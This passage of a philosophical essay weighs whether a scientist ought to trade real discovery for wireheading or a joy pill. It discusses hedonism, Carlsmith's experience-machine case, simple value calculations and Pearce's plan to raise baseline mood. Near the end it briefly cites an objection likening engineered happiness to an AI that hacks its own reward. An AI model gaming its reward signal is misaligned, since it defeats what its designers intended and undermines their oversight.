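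The object claim is more useful to him. If pleasure is all she ultimately wants, and she believes the pill would give her more of it over her whole life than anything else could, then she has a motive to take the pill and none to refuse. But a motive isn't a justification. A man who ultimately wants only revenge has a motive to burn down his neighbour's house, but it doesn't follow that he should. We could add the premise that people ought to do whatever best satisfies their ultimate desires, at least when nobody else loses by it. Many philosophers roughly accept this view of rationality. She would then be irrational to refuse the pill, but by the same premise, a scientist who ultimately wants to know how old the universe is should keep investigating instead of taking it.

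The worth claim does provide a justification for taking the pill. If only pleasure is good in itself, a life on the pill may be better for her than a life of research, whatever she wants. Whether she should take it still depends on whether it really delivers pleasure and whether she has a better option. It also depends on the effects on other people, unless the hedonist thinks that each person should consider only her own pleasure. Suppose the pill would give her 100 units of pleasure and research would give her 10. If her research would also spare other people more than 90 units of pain, a hedonist who counts everybody equally should tell her to keep working.

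Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) accepts a limit of this kind. The article asks whether it would really be outrageous to see the whole history of life on Earth as a step towards "utilitronium", hypothetical matter arranged to produce the greatest possible pleasure. But it says that for the foreseeable future even strict utilitarians have to work for bliss that still responds to information.

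A hedonist needs a further premise to justify wireheading someone else. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines Phoebe, a physicist who is close to a great theory and loves her family. She strongly wants to stay out of experience machines and has hung a notarised refusal on her front door. Her neighbour Allan, who has been reading philosophy, becomes convinced that only pleasure and pain matter. He drugs her, puts her in a machine, and replaces her with an android that her family will never be able to tell from her. Phoebe now has somewhat more pleasure, but her theories are false, even about the simulated physics.

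Another neighbour, Wendell, wants to take an axe to the tank. A hedonist can agree that Allan shouldn't have done it, for instance because people who are willing to kidnap others usually cause a lot of misery. But Wendell objects because Allan ignored Phoebe's refusal, whether or not doing so caused misery or made her life worse. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. He cares whether people reached their situation by their own efforts, and he might value an otherwise identical outcome differently if a hidden puppet master had brought it about. To defend Allan, the hedonist has to say that Phoebe's refusal doesn't matter in itself.

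### Feeling good and being good

The worth claim is the only one of the four that justifies wireheading without relying on what people want. A common argument for it is that we know pleasure is good simply by feeling it, but have no such direct knowledge that discovery is good. A hedonist who accepts this argument can trust his belief in the value of pleasure and dismiss the scientist's belief in the value of discovery.

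Carlsmith thinks this is a bad argument. He is willing to grant that people are directly aware of their own experiences, that pleasure has a feel of its own, and that they can't be wrong about how it feels. But he says that pleasure is "just another natural thing", and that knowing what it is like doesn't show that anyone should promote it.

He illustrates this with a conversation between a hedonist and a nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good and that he can't be mistaken about the feeling. The hedonist concludes that the nihilist can't be mistaken that pleasure is good. But the nihilist agreed only that pleasure feels good, which describes an experience, just as "it feels warm" does.

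The reply to the hedonist depends on what goodness is. Non-naturalists think it is distinct from everything in the natural world, including feelings, and they usually hold that it has no effects on us. If eating bricks were good and pleasure were not, pleasure would still feel the same, and we would be just as convinced that it was good. On this view, being directly aware of pleasure therefore doesn't show us that it is good.

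The hedonist can answer that we are aware of the goodness as well as the feeling. When I look at something yellow, I notice how bright the yellow is, and perhaps I notice in the same way how good a pleasure is. Carlsmith, who takes the example of yellow from the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, objects that brightness is part of how yellow looks, but on the non-naturalist's view goodness isn't part of how pleasure feels. The hedonist could suppose that we detect goodness through a special power of intuition. But then Wendell can say that he used the same power to detect that Allan did wrong.

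Naturalists think that goodness is a natural thing, which could be pleasure. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette defends such a view in *The Feeling of Value* (2016). As Carlsmith reconstructs it, our concept of goodness is the idea we form of the feeling that enjoyable things, such as hot baths and biscuits, have in common. We later mistakenly apply this concept to things outside our minds, much as we may think that the redness we experience is on the surface of a tomato.

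If Rawlette is right about what "good" means, then we are directly aware that pleasure is good, because this is just to be aware that pleasure is pleasant. But this conclusion depends on her definition, and experiencing pleasure can't tell us whether the definition is correct. Suppose somebody says that there is nothing good about a torturer's enjoyment of his work. Many people would agree, and those who disagree would usually call the claim false. On Rawlette's definition it is a contradiction, like saying that a bachelor is married. She accepts this consequence and defends it at length. Her arguments may succeed, but they are about language and concepts, so a scientist who values discovery can dispute them on equal terms.

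David Pearce, another hedonist whom Carlsmith discusses, says that the axis of pleasure and pain "discloses the world's inbuilt metric of value and disvalue", for reasons nobody understands. The nihilist will ask how Pearce knows this. Carlsmith has some sympathy with the thought behind Pearce's claim, since consciousness and value are both hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world, and our knowledge of them may have a common explanation. But he thinks such an explanation would probably also cover mathematics and other moral beliefs, so pleasure wouldn't be special.

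A hedonist could give up the idea of special access and say only that he is surer that pleasure is good than that anything else is. This is reasonable, and Carlsmith grants that our convictions about pleasure, and even more about pain, are unusually strong. But someone can be very sure that pleasure is good, somewhat less sure that understanding is, and still believe both. Carlsmith's criticism removes one reason for thinking that hedonism is better justified than other views, though it doesn't show that hedonism is false.

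### Two discoveries or a hundred units of joy

People who aren't hedonists usually still think joy is worth something, so a strong enough pill might tempt them too. Suppose a scientist who keeps working will make 2 discoveries and get 10 units of joy, while the pill would give her no discoveries and 100 units of joy. If she cares only about joy, she should take the pill.

If she also cares about discoveries, she might add the two together. Let D be the number of discoveries, J the amount of joy, and w how much joy she would give up for one discovery, leaving aside the joy that it brings:

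value = wD + J

Science is then worth 2w + 10 to her and the pill is worth 100, so she should stay in science only if w is more than 45. Each discovery brings her 5 units of joy, so she must value the discovery itself more than nine times as much as the joy of making it. Some scientists may, but many people who sincerely value discovery for its own sake probably don't.

She might instead multiply discoveries by joy. The table compares the three methods, with w set at 60, and adds a stronger pill.

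| How she values the outcomes | Science (2 discoveries, 10 joy) | Pill (no discoveries, 100 joy) | Stronger pill (no discoveries, 1,000 joy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy alone | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Weighted sum, w = 60 | 130 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Discoveries × joy | 20 | 0 | 0 |

With the weighted sum, she turns down the first pill and takes the second. Raising w means a pill must give more joy before she takes it, but she will still take any pill that gives more than 2w + 10 units. For people who use such a sum, Stock could be right that real discovery won't be able to compete, even if they all value it for its own sake.

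If they accepted the pill, that wouldn't show that they had only ever wanted joy, just as selling his grandfather's watch for a million pounds wouldn't show that a man had never loved it.

### What it takes to refuse every pill

Yudkowsky refused Stock's pills, which would simulate the joy of scientific discovery, without asking how much more fun than science they would be. A fixed weight on discovery can't explain a refusal like this, because enough joy would outweigh it. Multiplying the value of joy by the value of discovery, limiting how much joy can count, or following a rule against such pills might explain it.

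The product fits his view that full value requires both a discovery and someone's joy in it. If there are no discoveries, the product is zero however much joy there is. But J must count only the scientist's joy in actual discoveries. If it counted all her joy, making her 2 discoveries and taking the pill at weekends would give her a score of 2 × 110 = 220, compared with 20 without the pill. With J restricted this way, the weekend pill doesn't change her score, so if she wants to refuse it, she must also mind being deceived.

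The product is also hard to extend to the rest of life. Yudkowsky lists art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship among the things he values for their own sake. If we multiplied them all together, a life full of love and science but without art would be worth nothing. It makes more sense to work out the value of each separately and add them up. But he also wants to be rid of a headache for its own sake, so plain comfort presumably counts for something. An electrode that gave him an enormous amount of plain pleasure, without any illusion of discovery, could then outweigh everything else on the list.

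A limit on the value of joy would deal with this electrode as well. Suppose the scientist uses the weighted sum, but joy can contribute at most 50 units to it. The best possible pill is then worth 50 and science is still worth 2w + 10, so she refuses every pill as long as w is more than 20. A limit has some appeal, since the thousandth hour of bliss may well add less to a life than the first. A strict limit would make any joy above it worthless, but we could avoid this by letting the value approach 50 without reaching it. She would also need to treat suffering differently, because it would be alarming if worse pain hardly mattered past a certain point.

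The last possibility is a rule, such as never accepting a fake discovery in place of a real one. Many people refuse bribes this way, without working out whether the bribe is big enough. Yudkowsky's refusal sounds rather like such a rule, which would be a sensible precaution for anyone who expected to be tempted. But the rule also applies where refusing makes little sense. For example, a scientist with a week to live and no chance of finishing her work loses very little by spending that week in a happy delusion.

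A scientist can sincerely value discovery for its own sake and still be willing to give it up for a pill that brings enough joy. She would refuse every such pill only if she also multiplied the value of joy by that of discovery, limited how much joy could count, or followed a rule against the trade.

### Why the wirehead's approval counts for so little

The calculations so far use the values the scientist has when she chooses. An electrode might change those values and leave her very glad she had it put in. Defenders of wireheading sometimes argue that she should therefore trust her future self.

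But she has to decide with the values she has now, as the paperclip machine did when it chose the factory. Her later contentment is one of the outcomes she predicts, and it counts only as much as she now cares about being content.

Suppose a father is offered an operation that would make him stop caring about his small daughter and feel wonderful about it. He can foresee that afterward he would be delighted and wouldn't bother to feed her. He refuses, and nobody would say he had overlooked the fact that he would later approve of the operation.

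This explains why someone would resist a change to her values, but it doesn't show that her values are good. A bigot would, for the same reason, refuse an operation to make him kind. A value hedonist can therefore say that the scientist is judging the electrode by mistaken standards. But he needs an argument for hedonism to support this, and the scientist's approval of the electrode afterwards doesn't provide one.

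Her approval isn't good evidence that the change was good for her. On the discovery pill, she approves because she thinks she has made a discovery. If she found out what had happened, she might be furious, as Carlsmith says Phoebe would be if she could see herself in the tank. With an electrode that changes what she wants, she may know all the facts and approve anyway. But as Sotala's example of anti-wireheading showed, a surgeon could make her approve of almost anything. If she is certain to approve whether or not the change was good for her, her approval doesn't make it any more likely that it was.

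Not all approval after the event is worthless in this way. Children who are made to learn to read are usually glad of it later, and so are many people whose families talked them into treatment for depression. Their approval wasn't guaranteed, since plenty of adults still resent their piano lessons and patients complain about treatments that didn't help them. A wirehead's approval would be better evidence if she gave it after the effects had worn off, as the scientist who tries the pill once does.

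If instead every satisfied desire is equally good, including new ones the electrode creates, then a wirehead who wants only the current, and has it, is doing extremely well. But the same view implies that she would do even better on a drug that gave her a strong wish for two and two to make four, and most people would want a reason to have that wish in the first place.

### Objections that better technology would remove

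Many objections to wireheading apply only to current methods. For example, brain stimulation may produce craving without much pleasure, which would make it a poor choice even for a hedonist. But according to LessWrong's entry *Wireheading*, there seems to be no reason why a method that gives real pleasure couldn't be found, and this objection wouldn't apply to such a method.

*Wireheading Done Right*, published on the blog Qualia Computing in 2016, describes two further problems with drugs. Each dose has less effect than the last, and when the drug wears off, the user tends to feel the opposite of what she wanted. Overusing a calming drug leads to constant low-level anxiety, and overusing a stimulant leads to mild depression. Electrodes apparently avoid both problems, but some people and animals that use them neglect everything else. The essay expects better engineering to solve this too.

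Boredom might not be a problem either. *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* (first published in 1999) argued that we can tire of anything except pleasure itself, and that the right brain stimulation makes boredom impossible. Pearce's main evidence was that animals with electrodes never seem to tire of the lever. But Pearce (2026), under the same title, now says that the rat at the lever wasn't blissful and was, in a sense, "urgently miserable". If so, the rat isn't evidence that bliss never becomes boring. "Miserable" may also be too strong, because a lack of evidence that the rats enjoyed the current isn't evidence that they suffered.

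People also worry that wireheads would stop learning. This should trouble hedonists too, because a society that stops learning will never discover a safer or stronger source of pleasure. Whether wireheads would stop depends on how the device is designed. Someone whose pleasure is always at its maximum has no reason to investigate anything, but an engineer could let her pleasure rise when she learns something.

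Technology could prevent only some of the harm that wireheading does to other people. LessWrong's entry describes a civilisation of wireheads whom robots feed and look after. If the robots could also do a scientist's work well enough, nobody would go without a cure because she had wireheaded, but her daughter would still lose her mother.

No improvement in the pill would answer the objection that the scientist hasn't discovered anything. If engineers changed the pill so that she really did find things out, it would no longer be a substitute for discovery.

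### Raising the floor instead of pressing the lever

Pearce has argued since the 1990s that we should use biotechnology to abolish suffering, and he thinks wireheading has given this project a bad name. In his original essay, he complains that people who hear about it immediately think of either soma, the drug that keeps a shallow society docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, or the rat that presses a lever until it dies. Pearce instead proposes to change our genes so that our moods rise and fall around a much higher level than they do now. He considers drugs and electrodes only "dirty and inelegant stopgaps".

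For example, a scientist's mood might now be −5 after a failed experiment, 0 on an ordinary day and 5 after a success. After Pearce's change, those numbers might be 45, 50 and 55. She would still feel better when an experiment worked, by the same amount as before, so she could still learn something from her feelings about how the work was going, which she couldn't do on the discovery pill.

Suppose that this change raises her joy over a whole career from 10 units to 60 and that she still makes her 2 discoveries. She is better off by all three methods in the table, since her joy and her weighted sum each rise by 50 and her product rises from 20 to 120. The original pill, with its 100 units of joy, also becomes less tempting. With the weighted sum, she now needs a w of only 20 to turn it down, instead of 45. If she cares only about joy, though, she should still take the pill.

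These figures assume that she would go on making discoveries. Pearce's original essay gives some reason to expect this, since drugs that raise dopamine tend to make animals explore more and find more things rewarding. But those drugs act mainly on wanting, and Pearce says in his 2026 revision that his proposed change would have to act on the systems responsible for liking, such as the brain's opioid system. His original essay says that stimulating those systems directly produces "emotionally self-sufficient bliss". A scientist in that state might see no reason to go out to a cold telescope. Pearce would have to raise her enjoyment without weakening her curiosity, and the evidence about dopamine doesn't show that he could.

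His better evidence comes from people with severe depression. He reports that when brain stimulation works for them, they return to their work and relationships and their interests broaden, rather than pressing a button all day. This is encouraging, but these patients started out unusually unhappy, and relieving misery may affect curiosity very differently from making someone with a normal life permanently delighted.

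Pearce also answers a newer objection, that a person with engineered happiness would be like an AI that hacks its own reward. He replies in part that the AI's reward comes from outside and stands in for what its designers want. Humans have no designer to cheat, unless we count evolution, whose "aims" we have no duty to serve. But a scientist has her own aims, and her joy is often a sign that she is achieving them. If the engineering made her equally delighted with every theory, true or false, she would have lost something by her own standards. The objection is therefore good against constant bliss but much weaker against a higher level of happiness that still rises and falls.

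*Wireheading Done Right* has a more detailed plan for keeping people from getting stuck. It distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: fast (energetic), slow (relaxed) and spiritual (concerned with the big picture). The plan is to rewire the brain so that each kind gradually makes itself harder to feel and another kind easier. Two imaginary wireheads, Link and Leona, are full of energy in the morning, creative in the afternoon and deeply relaxed at night. They are always happy but never feel compelled to stay in one state. According to the essay, wireheading "should not imply the end of learning".

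However, much of what Link and Leona would learn is about states of consciousness. These would be actual discoveries, but a cosmologist may want to know about galaxies. The essay's reasons for exploring are also partly economic, which makes this kind of exploration at least partly a means to an end. The essay warns that happy people could lose out to ruthless competitors who don't care how anyone feels, and suggests that explorers might survive by selling what they learn about new and better experiences. Nobody has built anything like this, and the essay predicts that it will take billions of dollars of research.

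Still, anyone who values understanding for its own sake should find these proposals much more attractive than Stock's pill. She wouldn't have to choose between joy and discovery, and if the engineering left her curiosity alone, she would seem to have no reason to object. Carlsmith, who isn't a hedonist, calls casual scorn for the best possible pleasure foolish. A strict hedonist has reason to keep the rises and falls in pleasure only while they are useful. If machines could do all the work and research, he would have to recommend constant, maximal bliss, but a scientist who wanted to understand the universe would still want to investigate it herself.
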